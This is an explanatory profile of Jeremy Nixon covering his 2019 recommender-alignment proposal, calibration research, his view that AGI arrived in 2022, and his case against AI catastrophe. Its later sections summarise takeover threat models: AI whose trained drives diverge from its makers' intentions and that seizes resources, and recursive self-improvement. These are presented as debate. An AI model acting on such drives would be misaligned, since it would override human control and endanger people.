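# Jeremy Nixon (@JvNixon) on AGI, AI risk and effective altruism

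## Who is Jeremy Nixon, and what did the 2019 post on recommender systems argue?

Jeremy Nixon is a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur in San Francisco. He studied applied mathematics at Harvard, in the class of 2015, and joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, without a doctorate. There he worked on getting models to indicate when they are likely to be wrong. According to Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Jeremy Nixon*, he and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy founded a shared house for AI developers in 2022. The house was first called NeoGenesis and later AGI House, and Nixon has since tried to spread the idea to other cities. He now runs Infinity, a company that automates AI research, and posts on X as @JvNixon.

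Two movements help explain Nixon's position. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. They compare "cause areas", the problems to which people could devote money or careers. Many give very high priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and see AI as a leading possible cause. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a looser, mostly online movement whose adherents want faster development of AI and other technology. The two camps often attack each other. In Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026), a long podcast interview, Nixon said they have much more in common with one another than with a person in a standard job.

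Ivan Vendrov and Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 7 May 2019, and it won one of the Forum's monthly prizes. They proposed the software behind the Facebook news feed and the YouTube homepage as a new cause area, and called it one of the best available to altruists, especially those who could program or design products.

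### What is wrong with a feed

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large number. The post's central examples were Facebook, YouTube, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. It treated search engines and shops as marginal cases because their users state what they want by typing a query. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or humanity want. Vendrov and Nixon set a fairly demanding standard for recommenders, which should serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. This may differ from what people click on.

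The 2019 post argued that companies optimize recommender systems for numbers that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks, time spent and daily users, but only weakly related to what users care about. Thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power go toward raising these numbers. One imagined alternative was a system that users could tell "become more physically fit" and that would adjust its suggestions accordingly. Another was a monthly summary of how a user's hours were split between politics, sport and other topics, with a way to set a preferred split for the next month.

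They also wrote that the present systems were extremely addictive and that the side effects included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah checked the four sources linked in that sentence and found very little support for it. Two were news articles, which he discounted entirely. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, in which people, if anything, used Facebook to maintain relationships. The last was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah saw no reason to blame recommender systems for the effect when email might as easily be the cause.

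Shah was unsure whether feeds are harmful. He argued that if nobody can point to a definite problem, nobody can tell whether a given change to a feed will help or hurt, so a change that reaches a huge number of users could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. One author conceded the point about evidence, having come to the same view over the previous year. The post now opens with a note, dated 18 October 2021, that the evidence for concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative" and that the main argument does not strongly depend on it. The second claim is fair for the argument about AGI below, but less fair for the estimate of direct harm, which starts by assuming a loss of wellbeing.

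As a fallback, the same author argued that some changes would be good whether or not feeds do harm now, such as optimising for people's considered judgement of their past use, or opening the systems to outside researchers. Shah replied that each could go wrong. A model trained on too few considered judgements might score something terrible very highly because its training data included no similar case. People in a reflective mood might remove all their "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the product. Users who could talk to their feed might ask it for proof that the other side is awful, and get it. These cases were invented, but the benefits were hypothetical too, and neither side had an experiment to cite.

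An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more basic difficulty of not knowing what the question "why aren't recommender systems already aligned?" meant. Without a measure of alignment, the engineer asked, how would anyone tell whether they were making progress? The engineer thought people surely preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but noted that they ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Only a small fraction ever rate anything, and customisation tends to fail because nobody uses it. If following stated preferences made more subscribers cancel, should Netflix conclude that those people truly wanted to leave? The engineer added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions and has no direct reason to maximise viewing. Another commenter proposed asking whether the user is better off because the system exists at all, and reported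 trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations for that reason. That test settles some flagrant cases but doesn't give an engineer anything to optimise.

### The link to AGI alignment

The post's strongest argument, by its own account, was that work on recommender systems would carry over to the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual task. It argued that the two share technical sub-problems, and that because billions of people already use recommenders, researchers could test ideas and discard failures much faster than with systems that do not yet exist. It also argued that early successes would make money, which would attract more researchers.

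Vendrov and Nixon named five such sub-problems. One was robustness, which means keeping a system from failing badly on hostile inputs. Intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and firms gaming search rankings constantly attack recommenders, with more resources than any company could give a team testing its own product. Another was learning values from language. Language carries more information per second than any other signal people can give a machine, and people pick up values partly from stories, holy books and moral claims, so text may be an unusually faithful record of what humans care about.

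Vendrov and Nixon's third point was that good human feedback is scarce. Researchers would need methods that combine a few careful judgements with a large amount of easily collected data, for example by letting the system choose which cases a person should label. Recommenders get feedback of varying quality from millions of users, whereas academic work at the time relied on toy mazes and simulated robots. They also argued that a safe system may have to explain its choices and ask people what they meant. Their last point concerned human factors, the biases and limits of the people supervising the system. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued that AI safety needs social scientists. Vendrov and Nixon agreed, and also wanted product designers and business development specialists.

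Shah's second objection was that anyone whose real aim is AGI alignment should do whatever seems best for AGI alignment, and he did not expect that to be recommender work. Personal fit would rarely change this, since the two fields require much the same skills. The objection reflected his view that the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations nobody has seen before, which recommenders do not do. The author who replied thought that some do, because a small but growing share learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) and could produce complex new sequences of actions. Shah doubted it. He thought most such systems repeat what worked in the past, with a few giants like the game-playing program AlphaZero as possible exceptions. If he was right, recommenders could teach researchers how to write down a better objective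 and gather feedback, but little about controlling a system that plans.

The 2019 post also considers how the work might make matters worse. The first risk is false confidence. If the AI systems that people use every day came to seem empathetic and trustworthy, the public would become less sceptical and hand over more decisions, and the methods might then stop working above some level of capability. The second risk is misuse. A control that reduces anger can also increase it, a system that knows a user's long-term goals can become deeply embedded in the user's life, and a company could quietly bury criticism of itself. The third risk is that a partly aligned system might do harm that is harder to spot. A filter against anger would also hide justified anger, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina, and would suppress any political position that tends to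 upset people.

A commenter thought Nixon and Vendrov had underrated another danger, speeding up AI capabilities. This could happen because getting a system to do what people want also makes it more valuable, which attracts investment. Nixon has since given an account consistent with this. On the podcast NET Society, he said that language models reached people at scale only from 2022, once developers could use reinforcement learning to constrain the outputs to be helpful. That technique closely resembles the feedback research he and Vendrov had recommended for safety.

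### The estimate

To rank aligned recommender systems as a cause, Vendrov and Nixon first had to explain why no company had built them if they would be so good for users. They saw three possible reasons: aligned systems are worth little money, they are very hard to build, or the solution is a public good, which benefits everyone but doesn't pay any single firm enough to fund it. They settled on a mixture of the last two. They compared the problem to AlexNet, the 2012 program that made image recognition with neural networks work. Google did not fund that breakthrough, but invested heavily once it had happened. On this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and altruists can only make them arrive sooner. The median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years would bring them forward by three years. Vendrov and Nixon gave about a 30% chance that the model was wrong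 in a way that "dramatically undermines" the analysis.

The authors estimated the direct harm with a short calculation. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube reported more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix 140 million. The authors used a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, which is somewhat more than the sum of those figures but converts conveniently to 100 million days of human life per day, or 100 million user-years a year. They then assumed that time on an aligned system would be 1% better, a gain of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year. A QALY is one year of life in full health, and a year at half quality counts as half.

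The total depends on the 1% figure, for which they gave no source beyond saying that it seemed conservative. At 1%, each hour on a feed counts as a loss of 36 seconds of healthy life. They said the total might be off by a factor of a hundred either way. The top of that range, 100 million QALYs, equals all the time spent on feeds, so it would be right only if every hour on a feed were a total loss or if feeds did great damage to the rest of people's lives.

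To estimate how much aligning recommender systems would reduce the risk from AGI, Nixon and his co-author borrowed figures from 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organisation. It put the expected loss from AI risk at 3 billion QALYs (quality-adjusted life years) a year, and estimated that doubling the effort against it, then about $10 million a year, would cut the risk by about 1%. Nixon and his co-author guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, which reduces that 1% cut to between 0.01 and 0.1%, though they could also imagine a share of 0.1% or 90%. The 80,000 Hours method converts such figures into points for scale (the size of the problem), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and solvability (how much of it a doubling of effort would solve), and adds them up.

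| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders, direct harm | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| AI risk, through recommender work | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

On the same scale, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27, so the proposal ranked among the most urgent problems in the world. But the second row's score looks too high. In the scale column, 7 points cover a factor of 3,000 (from 1 million QALYs to 3 billion), so each point is roughly a factor of three, and a three-point lead is a factor of about thirty. Yet 0.01 to 0.1% of 3 billion is only 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, and the direct benefit is close to 1 million if doubling the effort solved most of the problem, as the authors thought it might. By their own inputs, the two rows should score about the same, and the part of the case they considered strongest adds much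 less than the table suggests.

Perhaps the table should not be given that much weight. A note signed only by Vendrov reads, "I have very low confidence that these numbers mean anything." The post does not say who wrote which part, so it is unclear how much Nixon contributed to the figures or whether he had more confidence in them.

Several commenters disputed the assumption that the missing piece was research. They argued that the algorithms already do what their makers intend, which is to hold attention, and that the obstacle is incentives. One author replied that most companies would start optimising for a well-tested measure of value to users if they had one, even if it slowed their growth somewhat, and pointed to Twitter's public call for ways to measure the "health" of conversations. Netflix may be a counterexample, because it seems to have had a decent measure and given it up. One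 commenter recalled that ten years earlier its system had seemed to aim almost entirely at films the user would rate highly, and had been very good at finding them, before the company moved to other metrics, though this is only one customer's impression.

### The paper of 2021

Nixon and Vendrov followed the post with *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021), which collected cases in which companies had changed their recommender systems to serve some human value. They wrote it with Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at Berkeley. Earlier versions appeared without Vendrov's and Nixon's names because their employer had decided to withhold them.

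The cases followed one pattern, and clickbait is the clearest example. Designers first notice that people click on certain headlines and leave at once, and they name the problem. Next they find a way to detect it. Yahoo and Facebook began with simple signals such as time spent on a page. Later Facebook and others paid people to label examples and trained classifiers on the labels, which worked better than hand-made metrics alone. Finally, designers can adjust the system by adding the new measure to the training objective, preferring software changes that improve it, or moving items up or down in the ranking directly.

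Some firms had gone beyond removing bad content. Spotify called a playlist fair if it included artists with different levels of popularity. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a stand-in for wellbeing. It had published nothing on whether anyone's wellbeing improved, so both Shah's doubt and the Netflix engineer's remain unresolved.

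Stray and colleagues criticised the practice as reactive. They argued that companies addressed problems one at a time, often after they had spread, and that fixing one could cause another. For example, switching from measuring clicks to measuring time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The problems that got attention were those visible to the designers and their friends. The paper proposed four directions meant to reduce the designers' influence over which problems were addressed.

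- Better measures of alignment, partly borrowed from the wellbeing surveys that governments use, with standard tests for each kind of recommender.
- Participation by the people affected. In one volunteer food-delivery service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to allocate deliveries. The researchers reported a better distribution, which participants also saw as fairer.
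- Interactive learning of values, so that users can correct a system as they go. An endlessly scrolling feed gives them almost no way to say what they want.
- Reliance on informed, considered judgement, for example by showing people a summary of their past month and asking how well it matched their goals.

The monthly summary comes directly from the 2019 post, which proposed using recommenders as a training ground for AGI alignment. Two years later, the authors were instead using ideas from alignment research to improve recommenders, and they justified the work by its value to users and society.

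The field they hoped for was still small. A workshop described in the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* produced what the organisers called the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) then drew on specialists from journalism, law, psychology and political science. It also drew on the social sciences for ways to measure whether a recommender serves a given value, which is roughly what the Netflix engineer had asked for.

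## What does Nixon say about AGI, on X and elsewhere?

On X, Nixon describes himself as "Automating AI Research", and several of his 2026 posts are about that work. One is about a system built by his company, Infinity, that ran 216 experiments to speed up a model on HP hardware. Another is about rebuilding, in ten hours, software like CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. A third treats language models as a communal memory. He has long been interested in this subject, and Greenberg (2021) interviewed him in *Knowledge Management and Deugenesis* about ways to store and organise knowledge outside one's own head.

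Aggregators reproduce only the headlines of these posts, and the headlines are evidence of what Nixon works on but not of what he believes. He explained his views on AGI at length in two February 2026 podcast interviews, with Manifold and NET Society.

### AGI since 2022

Nixon thinks AGI already exists and dates its arrival to around June 2022. That month, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let him use an early Claude in a Slack channel. He told Manifold that this was when he thought "okay, we have AGI". This was partly why he renamed NeoGenesis to AGI House.

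His argument rests on the word "general". Engineers used to train a separate model for each task. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could only classify images, and a new task meant collecting new data and training again. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across nearly everything on the internet, and it will then attempt any problem a user can put into words. Researchers call such systems foundation models. Nixon thinks this term let people avoid admitting that they had AGI. He treats human-level AI and superintelligence as separate ideas.

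The history of the term gives him some support. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traced its popular use to the early 2000s, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it to the computer scientist Ben Goertzel for a book about systems that would not be confined to one task. But Goertzel's definition in that book also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Legg has since said that an AGI must at least be able to do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. The Claude of 2022 was not confined to one task, but it would hardly have met either standard.

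The writer Robin Sloan made almost the same argument as Nixon, relying on the same word, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in January. Sloan contrasted language models with systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which engineers trained for a single purpose. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan added that nobody needs to wait for the industry to announce AGI.

Some industry leaders have started to claim that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told him, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang pointed out that the company would not have to stay that valuable, and later in the conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,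 said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test in September. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and found that no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a different kind of standard, which requires a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.

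Other researchers, including Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, divided human cognition into ten areas and gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57%, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. By that measure, the best model tested was little more than halfway to AGI three years after Nixon's date. Nixon does define the term, and his test is easy to apply because it only requires checking whether one model attempts all the tasks. But it sets a much lower bar than the others, and it doesn't measure how well the model does the tasks.

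### Does the definition settle anything?

Nixon thinks it matters when AGI arrived because the date changes what people should expect. If it arrived in 2022, humanity has already survived several years with it. He suspects that many people who fear AGI use the word to mean a system that kills everyone, which excludes any system that hasn't done so.

Nixon has a point, because people who expected disaster as soon as a machine became general, in his sense of the word, were wrong. But Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, replied during the interview that the people in Berkeley who worry about AI are thinking of a system that improves itself, far surpasses human intelligence and has aims of its own. Nixon agreed that this was a fair summary of their view. An early chatbot in a Slack channel had none of those properties, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a system that has all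 of them. Dating AGI to 2022 doesn't change their fear, which is about a later machine.

People who agree that AGI has arrived can also draw the opposite lesson. *agi is here*, a February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, said AGI had arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on the grounds that they could reason, plan and pursue goals. A commenter on the post borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of friends climbing a mountain into cloud. The friends may never agree on when they entered the cloud, and it may not matter, but at some point they should rope themselves together.

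Nixon has a better argument that does not depend on the word "AGI". He told NET Society that he mainly disagrees with people who long foresaw an AI race about whether everything converges on a single point after which the world changes. He sees capabilities improving continuously instead. This is a claim about how AI develops, so evidence could prove it wrong.

### A race without a finish line

When the interviewer on Manifold asked who would win the race to AGI, Nixon called the question "pretty ridiculous". He thinks the whole industry wrongly imagines a finite point that one team will reach first. He instead sees a race for customers, over whether a programmer uses Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex tomorrow and next year.

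Nixon argues that even if one lab is first to build a system that does AI research better than people do, it can't keep a monopoly, because rivals can hire away its engineers. Suppose Anthropic releases a coding tool that everyone is obsessed with for six months. Its rivals declare an emergency, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI in December 2025, and move people and money from other projects. The engineers who know how to build the tool are now worth more to a rival than to Anthropic, which already has the knowledge, and a rival with more capital can outbid it. Some of them leave, and Anthropic loses its lead. As evidence, Nixon says that the leading models had been closely matched for about three years and that several Chinese labs had caught up.

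He also thinks labs cannot hoard their best models, because they must keep releasing products to keep raising money. On NET Society he said labs now release a model less than a month after finishing it, down from about nine months. His example of the longer delay was GPT-4, but he dated it a year late, and the months he named are only six months apart. His claim about the shorter delay has not held up well either. In September 2026, just after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credited a mathematical proof to a more capable internal model.

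Aaron Wright, one of NET Society's hosts, asked whether a lab whose model can improve itself might withhold the stronger version and build a lasting lead. Nixon answered that no private use of a model would outweigh the need to raise capital and stay ahead of competitors' releases. That answer gets less convincing as AI does more of the research. The talent argument works because people who can resign hold the know-how, and a rival cannot hire away a model.

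The evaluator METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other developers. So Anthropic seems to agree with Nixon that its methods would help rivals if they leaked, but it also thinks it can keep some of them secret.

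### Fast, but limited

Nixon believes that AGI is already here, but he expects less of it than that might suggest. He uses a distinction from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, between a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Nixon thinks that language models are already superintelligent in speed, because a user can run many copies at once and have 500 books in five minutes, but that they are limited in quality. He said that they keep making stupid mistakes and cannot do what a theoretical physicist can. He traces this view to his time at Google Brain, where he found measuring how often models were wrong "very sobering".

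Nixon uses Bostrom's term "speed superintelligence" loosely. Bostrom's definition covers only systems that can do everything a human mind can, so it excludes one that cannot do a physicist's job. Nixon is describing a very fast system with uneven abilities, which he and others also call "jagged."

Model capabilities are still uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involve working at a computer's command line. There is no sign yet of a ceiling in the "time horizons" METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an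 hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Nixon could reply that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, where he would expect machines to do best. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though that improvement is harder to measure.

His example of the physicist has held up less well. In September, as AGI Society noted, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and had occupied mathematicians for generations. OpenAI says its internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalized and verified it. One could still argue that the model was only fast and did centuries of ordinary human thinking in a short time, since we can't tell from a finished proof which kind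 of superintelligence produced it. But if the proof is correct and speed alone can produce it, a ceiling on quality is much less of a limit than Nixon suggested.

### Infinity and self-improvement

Nixon's company exists to automate AI research, but he also told Manifold that he did not expect recursive self-improvement, where each gain makes the next one easier, to happen "very quickly". This is a large part of why he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

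Nixon founded Infinity in August 2025, and it announced $15 million in funding in July 2026, according to Webull's *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding*. Its AI agent, Ignition, writes kernels, the small programs that carry out the core mathematical operations on an AI chip. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that this is valuable because engineers have traditionally had to write and tune kernels for each type of processor, and companies with competitive chips still lose to Nvidia for lack of mature software. Ignition generates a kernel, tests it, measures the result and rewrites it. Human engineers set the direction, according to The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI*.

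Infinity's main result so far is with Corsair, a chip made by d-Matrix. Infinity reported that Ignition reached 92% of the chip's theoretical peak performance within ten hours of first using it, and that three leading models were running on the chip end to end within ten days. d-Matrix's *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026) describes running the whole of one of these models, Qwen3, on the chip. This is harder than running selected parts because the system has to keep track of everything it has already processed.

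The method needs a measurable score to improve. On NET Society, one host raised the common objection that models trained on human text can only recombine what people have already written. Nixon replied that models are superhuman at combining ideas, and that the bottleneck is finding out which ideas are good. A kernel is easy to evaluate because anyone can time it. He wants to build a general research agent that would work the same way in other fields, for example by testing aircraft designs in simulation or searching for an antibody that binds only to one patient's tumour. He hopes that within five years most scientific and technological progress will come through Infinity.

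The antibody is a much harder case than the kernel because a good binding score is only a sign that a drug might work, whereas a faster kernel is what the customer wants. An agent that optimizes hard for the score may find molecules that score well but fail in patients. Nixon and Vendrov made much the same complaint about optimizing for clicks in 2019.

By August 2026 Nixon sounded far less cautious. In Infinity's press release on Barchart, *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*, he said, "Recursive self-improvement just delivered a scientific breakthrough". He also said the company had built "a large part of an alternative to CUDA" in weeks, a more modest claim than the ten hours in the headline from X.

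The company counts Ignition as recursive self-improvement because it builds software that the next AI systems will run on. But a better kernel makes the same model faster and cheaper to run without making it smarter. This makes room for more experiments, which may lead to better models later. On this reading, the press release is compatible with what Nixon said in February, though readers wouldn't guess from it that he expected self-improvement to be slow.

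Other investors are betting on something stronger, AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop. Recursive Superintelligence, a company with fewer than 30 employees and no product, raised $650 million to build it, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence than either company's plans. If AI help has roughly doubled the pace of improvement on some tasks, and the improved models then help build their successors, a form of recursive self-improvement has begun. A doubling is far short of a runaway process, and it does not refute Nixon, who never gave a figure for "very quickly". But it does suggest he underestimated how soon recursive self-improvement would matter.

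### Automatable, but not automated

Nixon told Manifold that much of the economy will be automatable, but he doubts that much of it will be automated. He described waiting about 40 minutes on the phone with a government office in 2020 for someone to look up his record in a database and change it, which a website could have done twenty years earlier. He thinks many jobs exist because a manager wants a bigger budget or a company has no serious competitors, and that better software doesn't change either of these. He also expects politics to hold AI back.

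When the interviewer suggested automating 95% of the economy as a threshold for AGI, Nixon liked it as a concrete measure of progress but not as a definition. He thought the world could reach that threshold without any reason to fear for human survival, and perhaps without much benefit. His book generator, for example, makes him "the meta author of 10,000 books", but there were already more books than he had time to read.

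On NET Society he was much more bullish. He saw "some grounding" for the projection that AI would take over almost every knowledge-work job within five years, and said that automated research could unlock hundreds of important technologies a year. Part of the difference may be that he was responding to a host who had dismissed people who fear AI as naive people looking for meaning, and was explaining why they had a case. But he also said, speaking for himself, that the way all work is done was about to change, which is hard to reconcile with an economy that stays mostly as it is.

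## Why does Nixon think an AI catastrophe is unlikely?

Nixon told Manifold that he thinks the probability of doom is low, though he gave no figure. He thinks so partly because he expects AI to improve itself slowly and believes AGI arrived years ago without disaster. He directs most of his other arguments at the rationalists, a community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to reason without the usual human biases. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for about twenty years that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Nixon was reading LessWrong, the community's discussion site, by 2011, and later argued with MIRI's researchers in person. He thinks that on AI risk, the rationalists have fallen for the biases they set out to avoid.

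### The calibration research

Nixon traces some of his confidence to his own safety research. He says a central motive for his work on uncertainty at Google Brain was to prevent accidents. A model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on. If it can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, it can stop or hand over to a person. He says some of the methods went into Waymo's self-driving cars, which have to detect whether a person is present.

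Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, studied how to measure this kind of self-knowledge. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that things to which it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. The most popular measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's *N* predictions into *B* bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the share of correct predictions, *a*<sub>b</sub>, and the average confidence, *c*<sub>b</sub>. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin, *n*<sub>b</sub>:

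$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\left(n_1|a_1 - c_1| + n_2|a_2 - c_2| + \dots + n_B|a_B - c_B|\right)$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10, and if the model makes no other predictions, its ECE is also 0.10. If it also makes 300 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 180 right, the second bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.025.

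Chuan Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and many others did the same. Nixon and his co-authors showed that it can hide large errors. In one of their examples, a model makes 450 predictions at 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 58%, all correct. Both groups fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 55.3% and the accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is a nearly perfect 0.003. ECE also ignores everything except the model's top answer, although a doctor may care a great deal about the second most likely disease.

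The paper proposed measures that check each class separately and set the bins so that each holds the same number of predictions. When the researchers compared eight ways of correcting a model's confidence, different measures ranked them in very different orders. *V-ECE* (2026) says these adaptive bins fix part of the problem. It also notes that deep networks are systematically over-confident and that later designs only partly correct this.

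Nixon says this work convinced him that AI systems would not go as far or as fast as the most worried people believe. The paper can't support that conclusion. Its mathematics assumes that all the data come from the same source, and its experiments use standard image collections, so they don't show how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. Calibration also differs from ability. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A chess program can be badly over-confident and still beat every human player.

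A better version of the inference, which Nixon did not spell out, is that a system that makes mistakes without noticing them should fail at long plans, because the mistakes add up. If each step has a 1% chance of an unnoticed fatal error, a plan of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time, and taking over the world presumably needs a lot of steps. But the argument only works while models fail to catch their own mistakes. METR has measured rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which suggests that they are getting better at catching them. Over-confidence is also an odd reason for comfort, because Nixon's research was meant to guard against systems that are capable, wrong and sure of themselves.

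### Genies and paperclips

Nixon thinks Yudkowsky's fears came from "good old-fashioned AI", meaning programs built from hand-written rules and search. Such code is brittle, and one wrong character can stop it from running. A search for the best solution also tends to end at an extreme nobody intended. Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI as an over-literal genie. If asked to put a strawberry on a plate, it might destroy the world to become slightly more certain that it had done so. It might also turn the whole universe into paperclips if asked to run a paperclip factory.

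General AI instead came out of machine learning, which Nixon says the rationalists did not anticipate. He came away from a conversation in about 2017 thinking that Yudkowsky did not understand gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. He also told MIRI's researchers that their work on decision theory was irrelevant to deep learning.

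Nixon is partly right about the genie, in that today's language models usually understand what people mean. Anyone can ask one for help with a paperclip factory without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that an AI can understand a wish without caring about it, and that the danger was always that it wouldn't care.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, base their case on how modern AI is trained. They argue that engineers don't write an AI's goals. Instead, engineers run gradient descent until the outputs score well, and many different internal drives could produce the same good scores. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced humans who like sweet things and invented birth control. They expect an AI's drives to match its makers' intentions just as loosely. They argue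 that if such a system were far more capable than people, it would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

Whatever its faults, this argument isn't about brittle code. If anything, it applies better to neural networks than to hand-written programs, whose goals someone could at least read. It wasn't an afterthought either, since in a long exchange in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the abilities of GPT-3, a language model of the time, counted against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky granted that they were some evidence for a rival view.

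The comparison with evolution is open to challenge because a company can test a model thousands of times and retrain it before release, whereas evolution never inspected its results or planned ahead. This is reassuring only if the tests find the problem. The argument's last step also requires an AI far more capable than people, which Nixon doubts will come soon. The dispute is therefore about how far and how fast AI will advance, and the comparison with evolution doesn't help settle that.

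### Pascal's mugging

Nixon calls the idea of P(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, "inherently" a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should wager on God's existence even if it seems unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky himself introduced the mugging in 2007 as a puzzle about this sort of reasoning. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Even if the victim thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, a threat to kill 10<sup>20</sup> people carries an expected loss of 100 million lives, so paying five dollars seems worthwhile. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number, so anyone willing to make up a large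 enough threat could control everything the victim does.

According to Nixon, talk of extinction works on people in the same way. People who are told there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone may feel they should spend every waking minute reducing it slightly. He supports this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the book Nixon cites, Kahneman gives a 1% chance of a gain a "decision weight" of 5.5, on a scale where certainty is 100. Nixon adds that people feel no difference between one in a thousand and one in many trillions.

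This may well describe how some people come to panic about AI, but it has problems as an argument about the size of the risk. Kahneman's weights are higher than the actual probabilities when the odds are low, but lower as the odds rise, and a 50% chance gets a weight of only about 42. If catastrophe were that likely, prospect theory would predict too little worry. And if people can't feel the difference between small probabilities, they have a good reason to use explicit numbers such as P(doom).

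A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is also a strange example of Pascal's mugging. With about 8 billion people alive, it comes to 8 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future, and a government would be reasonable to take that risk seriously.

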